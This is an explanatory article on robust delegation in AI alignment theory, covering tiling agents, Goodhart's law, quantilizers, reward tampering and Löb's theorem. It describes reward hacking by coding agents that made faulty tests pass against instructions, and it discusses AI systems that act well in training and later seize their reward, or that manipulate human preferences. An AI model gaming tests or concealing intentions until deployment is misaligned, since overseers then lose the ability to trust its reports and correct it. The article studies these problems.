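# Robust delegation: how an agent can trust a more capable successor with its goals

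## The problem of handing goals to a more capable successor

Robust delegation is the problem of getting a more capable agent to reliably pursue the goals of the less capable agent that built it or grew into it. An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach goals, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The name comes from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents robust delegation as one of four open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. The other three are how such an agent should make decisions, how it can model a world larger than its mind, and how it can keep its parts from working against it. All four belong to agent foundations, a field that seeks a basic theory of agency before engineering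 methods.

### Agents inside the world they act on

Most theories of rational choice describe an agent that stands outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" and illustrate them with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Marcus Hutter, is Alexei's mathematical counterpart. It assigns a probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, giving more weight to shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it is more powerful than any of the environments it considers.

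Emmy, the other character, lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. She can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. These four traits make an agent embedded. Every human has them, and so does any AI system that runs on physical hardware.

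Emmy's size and makeup lead her to delegate. Because the world is big, she may be unable to reach her goals as she is, and her ability to think may be one of her limits. Because she is made of parts, she can make a tool, make another agent, or learn and grow. These are worth doing only if the result is more capable than she was.

Alexei learns too, but more simply. He starts with every possible game in mind and rules out the ones that conflict with what he sees, which is roughly what theorists mean by Bayesian updating. His later self has more information than his earlier self but is no better at thinking. The usual argument for Bayesian updating is, in effect, that no other way of learning keeps an agent's earlier and later actions from working against each other. Emmy cannot learn this way because the true world was always too large for her to hold in mind, and agents that learn in other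 ways tend to come into conflict with their future selves. She has good reason to become more capable, but under the standard theory she has no assurance that her more capable successor will still want what she wants.

### One problem in three forms

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party relies on another to act for it and the two may want different things. Robust delegation is an odd case because, as Demski and Garrabrant write, each party in its own sense "has all of the power". The initial agent decides exactly what its successor will be like, which no employer can do with an employee, but the successor is far more intelligent than the agent that designed it.

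The problem takes three forms in their account. In the first, the AI alignment problem, a human tries to build an AI system that will help with the human's goals. In the second, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 as the tiling agents problem, an agent tries to ensure it can trust its own future selves. In the third, an AI system has to build a more intelligent successor that remains trustworthy and helpful. These could well occur in sequence. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) thought it likely that people would specify a generally intelligent system, which would then create or become a superintelligence, rather than specify a superintelligent system directly. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system reasoned about its successor, a step no human would carry out.

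The term "tiling" comes from *Tiling agents theory* (Yudkowsky), which compares agents that build successors very similar to themselves to repeating tiles on a plane. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines the term more exactly: a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time, in itself or in its successors. This rests on a definition of trust in which one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. Any claim of trust is therefore relative to a particular range of possible modifications. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of trust and does not depend on honesty or track record.

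The definition works in either direction. Demski and colleagues treat corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, as a case in which the AI trusts humans and leaves them alone. Tiling also matters for systems that nobody intends to let modify themselves. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) points out that the makers of an AI that would remove its own safety constraints are effectively in a fight with it and have to keep denying it the opportunity.

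Demski and Garrabrant argue that treating building a successor as a more specialised activity, separate from making decisions or having beliefs, is a leftover of the dualistic picture. An embedded agent's future self is part of its environment, something it can influence and whose behaviour it needs to reason about. There is then no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and making sure that one's own goals stay the same. In a comment under their post *Robust Delegation* (2018), Garrabrant wrote that people feel a large difference because they find it much easier to change themselves over time than to clone themselves and change the clone, but he did not regard that as fundamental.

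Trusting a future self and trusting a machine one builds seem to be problems with the same structure, but they seem to require different work. A person wakes up with yesterday's desires without having written any of them down, while a programmer has to put the desires into the machine. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that constructs another agent faces more directly the problem of value loading, which means getting the intended goals into the thing it builds.

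Their human analogy is royal succession, or more generally the founding of organisations that should keep to their purpose over time. A monarch can choose and educate an heir, but the heir will face unforeseen wars and famines alone. The founder of a charity can write a charter, but later trustees will have to decide what it means in circumstances it does not mention. The analogy leaves out the gap in ability, though. An heir is about as clever as a monarch, and people of ordinary intelligence can usually tell when a charity has drifted from its purpose.

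### The difficulty from each side

The initial agent may not fully understand its own goals, and if it cannot specify them in exact detail, it can hardly guarantee that a successor will help achieve them. It also needs to give up some control. The point of delegating is to avoid doing all the work itself, so the successor should learn things the initial agent does not know and use skills it lacks.

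Soares and Fallenstein observe that a parent agent cannot vet a more capable successor by checking what it would do in every scenario. If the parent could do this, the successor would not be any smarter. They note that existing methods of program verification could show that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that an artificial general running an entire war would be harder to verify, because it has far more autonomy and can come up with strategies that nobody expected.

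The successor might be malicious, and Demski and Garrabrant add that "we don't even know what it means not to be." Even if the initial agent could inspect every part of its successor, it would have no definition of "not malicious" to check it against.

A successor that wants only to help is also in an awkward position. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, in which an AI system tries to choose helpful actions while working out what a human wants. Suppose a smart adult plays the AI's part and a toddler plays the human's. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything. Or the toddler may be pursuing something, but in terms that the adult can see make no sense, such as wanting the moon brought indoors. The adult may also notice that the right questions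 can make the toddler seem to want almost anything.

Perhaps the worst problem is that the helper's questions can determine the answers it gets. It can then obtain consent every time for whatever it was going to do anyway, even without any ill will. More generally, the helper has to be "bigger" in some sense to be more capable, which seems to imply that the party it helps cannot supervise it very well.

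### Choosing for a later self

The mismatch in size can be stated exactly in updateless decision theory (UDT), which goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent that follows UDT responds to an observation in the way it would have wanted to commit to before it had observed anything, rather than choosing the action that is best given what it has just observed.

A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows the appeal of UDT. In the version that Demski and colleagues give, a being that predicts the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that has seen heads and reasons from there will refuse, since paying only loses it money. Before the toss, the same agent would have preferred a policy of paying, because an even chance of gaining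 $100 or losing $10 is worth $45 on average, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Under the two most common decision theories, the earlier and later selves therefore disagree, so the earlier self has a motive to tamper with the later one. Under UDT, the later self pays, as the earlier self would have wanted.

An agent that settles its choices in advance has many more options to compare than one that waits. Suppose an agent has 2 possible actions and may receive any one of 10 possible observations. If it waits for the observation, it has 2 actions to compare, but if it decides in advance, it has to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. There are 2 possible actions for each of the 10 observations, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. With 20 possible observations there are 1,048,576, while the agent that waits still compares 2 actions. The agent's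 earliest self has to choose among these policies, and it has had the least time to learn and improve.

An agent that chooses its responses one at a time can do worse than one that chooses them together. Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, now known as UDT 1.0, judges each response from the standpoint of the uninformed earlier self, but considers only the current observation. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, learns that it is on its second try, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If the agent believes its other self will probably press red, red looks better than green, and it can end up with $5 instead of $10.

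Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, avoids the trap and finds the $10 by comparing whole policies. There are only four policies here, but Demski and colleagues consider such a comparison infeasible for a powerful agent in a rich world. Realistic agents have to do some new thinking when they meet a new situation.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains how UDT relates to trusting a successor. Simple models of UDT assume an agent that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and has only facts about the world left to learn. Such an agent starts out as powerful as it will ever be, so it can fix a policy at the beginning and let its later selves follow it without thinking. A real agent also has logical uncertainty, meaning it lacks the computation to work out everything that follows from its beliefs. Its later selves will have made logical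 discoveries that the first self lacks the capacity to plan for. The first self can only choose a complicated program to run later, which hands control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand.

### Where the term comes from

Garrabrant's October 2017 post defined robust delegation as how a limited agent might direct a more powerful one. He had first called this problem "subagent alignment". Parts of the problem are older than the post. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, which MIRI announced in December 2014, described a smarter-than-human agent as "embedded within and computed by" a complex universe. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, including one on reasoning about smarter successors, one on corrigibility and one on learning values. Demski and Garrabrant later grouped these topics under one heading, whereas the agenda had kept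 them in three separate divisions.

They published their account in 2018 as a series of illustrated posts, followed by a paper in early 2019. In August 2020 they substantially revised all versions. According to MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020), the additions included discussions of logical uncertainty and of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measurable proxy for a goal to diverge from the goal once someone optimizes the proxy.

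Robust delegation divides into two tasks. The first, value loading, is to state what one wants in a form that survives strong optimization. Goodhart's law applies mainly here, because people do not know exactly what they want, and a strong optimizer magnifies small differences between what they say and what they mean. The second, tiling, is for the initial agent to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict, which would be difficult even if the goal were stated perfectly. Progress on one task may not help with the other. Demski can imagine researchers entirely solving the tiling problem for AI systems with fully specified values and still learning little about when humans can trust an AI.

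## Why a stated goal fails under strong optimization

An agent that builds a successor has to give it a goal, and in practice the stated goal is a measurable proxy for what the agent wants. For example, a school board that wants education measures test scores. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to become a worse measure of the real goal once it is optimized. The economist Charles Goodhart made this observation in 1975 about attempts to use statistical regularities for control. Manheim and Garrabrant point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that the law matters more as more power goes into optimizing the proxy, so it matters more for a successor that is meant to be a better optimizer than its maker.

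Garrabrant's taxonomy of 2017 distinguishes four mechanisms, which he called regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

### Regressional: the best score is partly luck

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for noise. Demski and Garrabrant's example is drafting basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but a coach who expects this trend to be as strong among the players chosen will be disappointed.

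Suppose the true value y of a plan is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent sees only a score x, which is y plus independent noise with the same distribution. The score then has variance 2, half of it from y, so the expected value of y given x is x/2. A plan that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5. The scoring method is unbiased, since the errors average zero for a plan of any given value, but choosing a plan for its high score introduces a bias. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an illustration by James Smith and Robert Winkler in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average.

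A more capable successor compares more plans. With 1,000 plans of the kind above, the top score averages about 4.6, and with a million it averages about 6.9. On average, half of the top score is noise in both cases. The winner's true value also rises, so extra search still helps here. The noise does harm when the agent compares the winner with an option whose value it knows well. If the agent takes scores at face value, it will reject an option known to be worth 2 for a plan that scores 3 but is worth 1.5 on average.

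The remedy is to replace each score with a Bayesian estimate, the expected value of y given the score. In the example, this halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, but in other cases it changes which plan the agent should choose. Demski and Garrabrant consider noise that is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. A plan that scores 10.5 then almost certainly has a value of 0.5, while a plan that scores −8 almost certainly has a value of 2, so the agent should choose the second plan despite its much lower score.

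Bayesian estimates are often infeasible to compute. They also assume realizability, meaning that the agent's prior (the probabilities it starts with) covers the true situation. If the noise in the first example has variance 9, a plan that scores 3 has an expected value of only 0.3, but an agent whose prior rules out such noise will still expect 1.5. An embedded agent can't safely assume realizability because it is smaller than its world.

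### Causal, extremal and adversarial failures

Causal failures occur when someone acts to raise the proxy and the action breaks its link to the goal. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one won't make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "metric manipulation" for cases like a teacher changing students' grades, which raises the measure of learning without any learning. Even someone who understands the system can cause such a failure. For example, a planner who uses wind-speed data to site windmills may build so many that they change the wind. A capable successor has more ways to act on a measure directly, including ways its maker never considered.

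The remedy is for the agent to have correct counterfactuals, or beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently. Nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of these for embedded agents. Machine learning systems usually learn from correlations, and Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi found in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that learning without accounting for causal structure leads the proxy and the true goal to diverge.

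In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the world into a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Height generally helps in basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk, so he would have struggled to play. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The first is that a simple model may fit the observed range well because the terms it leaves out are small there, but those terms may dominate further out. The second is that the relationship itself may be different in the extreme region. This can happen because the measurement goes wrong, as when an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. It can also happen because a different process is at work, as when the relationship between altitude and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

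A model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) shows how optimizing a proxy can help at first and then do harm. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, illustrates the model with a world that has two valuable features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. Suppose the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with a true value of 6, and an optimizer maximizes only x. It can first use spare resources to raise x to about 3.6, which lifts true value to about 6.6. After that, it can raise x only by reducing y. It ends with y at zero, so x and true value are both about 4.25.

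Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, in models of this kind, an optimizer that reaches the maximum of its proxy has driven every feature the proxy omits to its lowest possible level. If any omitted feature were higher, the optimizer could lower it and use the freed resources to raise something it measures. This does not always leave the world worse than it started. In Neth's example, a world that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 improves slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Neth shows that optimization does end in a loss if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every reachable world in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. This condition seems plausible for most things people value, though the result concerns the long run and does not establish how soon the loss arrives.

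A Bayesian prior could in principle anticipate extremal failures, but the successor will have optimized its proposals to look good under that prior. Demski and Garrabrant note that human judgement would not be reliable then either. A proxy may show no sign of failure under weak optimization, so an initial agent could test it thoroughly at its own level of ability and see it fail only when its successor optimizes it. Neth considers stopping as soon as true value starts to fall. This requires someone to notice the fall, which may come late, and an AI system that lets people switch it off.

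In an adversarial failure, another agent manipulates the proxy to serve its own goals. Aspiring basketball players might lie about their height. According to a story that may not be true, the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent can face an adversary even when it builds its own helper, because a large enough space of possible plans or programs is bound to include some that implement adversarial strategies. A stronger search is more likely to find them. They are hard to catch in advance, since an adversary does best to behave well until testing is over. Keeping the proxy secret may work against weak adversaries, but researchers know very little about how to defend it against more intelligent ones.

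In Demski and Garrabrant's account, regressional failures appear first as optimization grows stronger, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones, roughly in that order. An agent that has dealt with the early kinds may therefore think it has overcome Goodhart's law when it has not yet optimized hard enough to encounter the later ones.

### Criticism of the taxonomy, and a measured case

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart is not an instance of Goodhart's law. If a seven-foot basketball player is still better on average than a six-foot one, height is as good a measure among the tallest players as it was before, so the relationship between height and ability hasn't broken down. The name does seem wrong, but an agent that ignores the effect will still make worse choices.

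The post also calls the adversarial category too broad. It objects that the taxonomy defines some kinds statistically but the adversarial kind by the presence of an agent, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. Its author has mostly come to accept this as the best anyone can realistically do. In reply, Manheim agreed that the adversarial kind was less clear than the others. He added that, in his later work, every failure involving several agents is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, the term "adversarial" identifies the agent that breaks the proxy, and the other three terms describe the ways a proxy can break.

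A large study of AI coding agents shows the overlap. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to alter the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to abort and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer. The study comprised 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models, most of them on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

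Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Cheating was much more common when one added sentence explained that the system labels code as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of the single agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not read it and whose team record was empty. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating spread even when the cheats were rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Models differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

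Vaid does not assign these results to a Goodhart mechanism. They best fit metric manipulation, a causal failure, because the agents changed the test result without making the code correct. But they also fit what Manheim and Garrabrant call "cobra effects", an adversarial failure in which someone offers an incentive and another agent manipulates the metric in response. The experiments offer little evidence about the order in which the four kinds of failure appear, because they mainly varied what the agents read, not how strongly they optimized. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had the same sort of flaw.

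### Optimizing less: quantilizers

Typical actions mostly avoid extremal failures, so one response is to limit optimization enough to stay within the typical range. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, which starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, ranks the actions by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction f. The distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action.

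The guarantee takes a few lines to derive. Let P(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and let e(a) be the amount by which the proxy overstates its value, where e(a) is never negative. The designer does not need to know where the errors are, only that their average under P is at most c:

Σ P(a) e(a) ≤ c, summed over all actions.

The quantilizer gives each action in the top fraction the probability P(a)/f and every other action the probability zero. Its expected error is

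(1/f) Σ P(a) e(a), summed over the top fraction only.

Because no error is negative, this smaller sum cannot exceed the sum over all actions, which is at most c. The expected error is therefore at most c/f. If c is 0.02, the bound is 0.2 for the top 10% of actions and 2 for the top 1%. As f approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer, and the bound grows without limit.

The proof fails if errors can be negative. Suppose the proxy overstates the value of the top 1% of actions by 100 and understates the rest by 1. The average error is 0.01, within the limit of 0.02, but a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has an expected error of 100. The proof holds if every underestimate counts as zero, but the designer must then bound the average overestimate, which is 1 here. In *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey argues that this is a serious limitation for fully general tasks, because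 real actions can have enormous hidden effects in either direction. If so, a designer who knows only that good and bad effects roughly balance on average can get a guarantee only by copying the trusted distribution exactly.

Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly over a series of decisions. At f = 10%, a quantilizer makes any single action at most ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If it chooses separately six times, it can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely.

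Demski and Garrabrant ask where the trusted distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate c or decide how much risk to accept. Lowering f seems to improve performance while it raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects on practical grounds that weaker optimization restricts all planning and reduces performance too much for the safety it provides.

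Perhaps the most important objection for robust delegation is that quantilizers probably do not tile. A quantilizer has no special reason to build another quantilizer, or to keep its own procedure when it improves itself. MIRI pointed out that it might at least avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer, if doing so is rare in the trusted distribution. If a person would hand over to a maximizer once in a million decisions, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would do so at most once in 10,000. This makes one bad kind of successor unlikely but doesn't give the quantilizer a reason to build a safe one.

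### Pointing at values instead of stating them

None of these failures would arise if the successor optimized the goal itself. Perhaps a successor more intelligent than its maker could work out what its maker wants, and the maker would only have to point it in the right direction. The simplest way to do this is with a reward button that programmers press when the system does something they like. But a system that maximizes reward would get more of it by taking control of the button, which researchers call wireheading. It might behave well throughout training and take control only after deployment.

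Moving the button into a sealed box inside the agent does not help, even if the box is intelligent and punishes tampering, because an agent that understands its situation still gains by taking over the box. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an alternative that he called an observation-utility maximizer. A reward maximizer predicts what the box will output after the agent carries out a plan, whereas Dewey's agent predicts the outcome of the plan and uses the box as it is now to score that outcome. Suppose a plan would rewire the box so that it always gives the top score. The reward maximizer expects the top score and favors the plan. Dewey's agent gives the plan a low score, because its present box evaluates a future in which the box is broken and nobody is better off.

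Dewey's agent can also learn its goal over time. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that this does not bring back wireheading in its usual form, because the rule for updating the goal is an abstract part of how the agent evaluates plans, and tampering with hardware does not change that rule.

Someone still has to write a learning rule that refers to what humans want, and the agent has to identify humans in the world. Even then, the agent may find it easier to change what people want than to satisfy them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent tasked with satisfying human preferences could have a motive to give it to people. "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked," they write, and they leave open whether this is extremal, causal or a fifth kind of failure. They want a stable pointer to values, which is a way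 of referring to values that does not encourage the agent to tamper with them.

A stated goal may fail partly because of where the feedback comes from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. For every possible world there is another in which each true reward r, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1 − r, and the sensor errors differ so that the robot observes exactly the same things. A strategy that does well in one world does equally badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues proved that if any pattern of errors is possible, every strategy has a worst-case loss at least half as large as that of the worst strategy.

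Learning therefore requires some limit on the errors, and even under strong simplifying assumptions, agents that use Bayesian reasoning to correct for them can still do almost as badly as possible. Changing the feedback loop helps more. In standard reinforcement learning, the evidence about a state's value comes from that state, so the robot's only information about the shower comes from the broken sensor there. In what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning, the evidence comes from other states, as when a supervisor in the laboratory tells the robot the value of standing in the shower. If the reports from at most q states are false, and the robot gets reports about the shower from more than 2q states, most of those reports will be true.

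In robust delegation, such feedback would naturally come from the initial agent, but that agent may not know enough to judge what its successor is doing. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 making the initial agent more capable by simulating many copies of it in a large tree, with each copy working on part of a problem. Demski and Garrabrant reply that the initial agent would need to know how to divide up problems safely. With so much computing power, it could easily resort to brute-force search and run into Goodhart's law again.

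## Trusting a successor whose actions cannot be predicted

Even if an initial agent has stated its goal perfectly, it still has to decide whether to let a more capable successor act on that goal. It can't check each of the successor's actions beforehand because it can't predict them. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to visiting a new city. A driver might plan the route beforehand but not each step, and trusts their later self to work out the rest.

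Vingean reflection, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning that justifies this kind of trust without predicting particular actions. The wiki entry *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win and play well. Similarly, a chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't know what she will think of, but she expects it to help her win.

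### Why standard decision theory has no room for this

Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. The rules of chess determine which moves are best in every position. A logically omniscient agent that believes its later self will play the best move therefore already knows what it will play in each position, even if it does not know which position will arise. Deep Blue's programmers believed that the machine would play well, but they did not know which moves it would choose. The standard theory cannot represent this state of belief.

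MIRI's *New report* (2015), which carries the abstract of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, considers agents that use formal proofs to reason about successors whose actions they cannot predict. A proof can show that every action a successor might take has some property, without identifying the individual actions. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would rely entirely on proofs, but considered proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time.

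Yudkowsky gave another reason for studying proofs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the post that announced his paper with Marcello Herreshoff. An agent that modifies itself many times must avoid even a small, independent risk of disaster at each change, because the risks accumulate. If each change still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being catastrophic after testing, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 changes is about 63%. Proofs leave no such risk at each step if their axioms are true. He limited the argument to certain kinds of self-modification, which take place in the highly predictable environment of a computer chip.

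### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them, and let □P mean "T proves P". An initial agent has a goal G. It takes an action b only if T proves b → G, the statement that if it takes b, it will achieve G. The agent is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Its reasoning would go as follows:

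1. The initial agent reads the successor's code and sees that the successor acts only on proofs. T therefore proves that if the successor takes an action b, then □(b → G).
2. To approve the successor, the initial agent needs T to prove something more, namely that if the successor takes an action b, then b → G is true.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs the principle □(b → G) → (b → G). In words, if T proves that an action achieves the goal, then the action does achieve it.

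Anyone who relies on T presumably accepts this principle. But Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, prevents T from proving it in any useful case. The theorem applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic. In words, if T proves that a proof of P would make P true, then T proves P. In symbols:

□(□P → P) → □P

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves L, then P". Assume that T proves □P → P. If T proves L, then T also proves that it does, since checking a proof is simple arithmetic. T therefore proves P, by the meaning of L. All of this reasoning can take place within T, so T proves □L → □P. Combined with the assumption, this gives □L → P, which is what L means. T therefore proves L, so it also proves □L, and P follows.

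Now suppose that T proves □P → P for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, T then proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. When P is 0 = 1, □P → P means that T never proves 0 = 1, and therefore that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

Adopting the principle only for the sentences the agent needs does not help. If T proves □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b the successor could take, then by Löb's theorem T also proves that every one of those actions achieves the goal, including the worst. If T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the agent can accept its successor's proofs only about actions that T already proves will achieve the goal. The agent would need to be able to vet the actions itself, which Vingean reflection was supposed to avoid.

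The argument applies even if the successor is no more capable than the original agent. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) treat leaving one's code unchanged as a choice of successor too. An agent that relies on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, then cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites of itself.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine cannot prove its own theory consistent, so it cannot approve a new version that uses the same theory. It also has trouble proving that any alternative is strictly better than carrying on, because it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the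 machine could prove anything, so carrying on might happen to lead it to approve the best possible policy.

### Ways around the obstacle, and their costs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) explore several ways for an agent to approve a successor despite Löb's theorem. The simplest is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory be the previous one plus the axiom that whatever the previous one proves is true. Each theory then proves the previous one sound, so an agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅.

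After seven rewrites, the line of successors reaches T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in the same way. Starting at a higher level only delays this, even if that level is an infinite ordinal number, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, which is odd for an agent built to be more capable.

One way to try to avoid the countdown is to number the theories the other way, so that T₀ proves T₁ sound, T₁ proves T₂ sound, and so on without end, but the naive version of this is inconsistent. Every proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ when every theory's number in it is raised by one, so T₀ can prove that T₁ proves everything T₀ does. Since T₀ also proves that whatever T₁ proves is true, it proves its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

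Yudkowsky and Herreshoff block this move by adding a condition. Logicians can give every possible proof a code number. In the repaired chain, Tₙ assumes that Tₙ₊₁ is sound only if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the condition holds for every n, and simple arithmetic can confirm it for each particular n. Arithmetic cannot prove that it holds for all n, because such a proof would show that ZFC is consistent. Each theory can therefore prove the next one sound, but none can prove that the chain continues forever, so raising all the numbers is no longer a safe step.

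The repaired theories are consistent but unsound. T₀ proves that ZFC contains a contradiction, which is false if ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians generally assume. An agent would be acting on a theory with at least one false theorem.

Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a chain of sound theories in December 2013. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* keeps the condition but weakens what each theory assumes about the next. If the condition holds at n, Tₙ assumes only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

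This is enough for goals of the form "X never happens", such as "the world is not destroyed", provided that the world is computable. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that a plan will never destroy the world, but the plan would in fact destroy it on day 500. A finite calculation would show this, and Tₙ₊₁ could prove the result. Tₙ₊₁ would then prove both that the world survives and that it does not, so it would be inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can rule this case out and conclude that the plan is safe.

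The argument does not work for goals of the form "X eventually happens", since no finite calculation can show that something never will. Fallenstein and Soares extend it to some agents that maximize total reward. If later rewards count for less, so that the possible total is finite, and every quantity is computable, then a finite calculation can refute "this plan earns at least as much as that one" if it is false. Fallenstein shows that, from some point in the chain onward, the theories all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength, whereas T₇ to T₀ keep getting weaker.

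Results in logic limit how far this can go. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) discusses 2-consistency, which is stronger than consistency and also rules out certain false theorems. No program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. A theory that proves the next one fully sound also proves it 2-consistent, so if a program can list an endless chain of such theories, the chain must contain false theorems somewhere. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore could not have kept false theorems out of their chain with a cleverer construction.

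Their other method, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. They add a symbol k, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and this axiom for every statement φ about k:

if k > 0, then □φ(k) → φ(k − 1)

If the theory proves a statement about k, the initial agent may conclude that the statement is true of k − 1. So when a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the initial agent can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps.

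The axiom does not lead to a contradiction. If k is 0, it requires nothing. If all the axioms hold when k is some number n, then everything the theory proves is true when k is n, which is what the new axiom requires when k is n + 1. So k can be as large as one likes.

The drawback is that the theory cannot prove that k is greater than 0, since 0 satisfies all the axioms, so the agent's approval of its successor always depends on a condition it cannot confirm. People studying the agent from outside can see that k may be arbitrarily large, but it isn't clear what k would represent for the agent.

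### Putting off a task forever

An agent can also trust its successors too easily. In an example from Fallenstein and Soares, an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It can press the button now or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step with its code unchanged.

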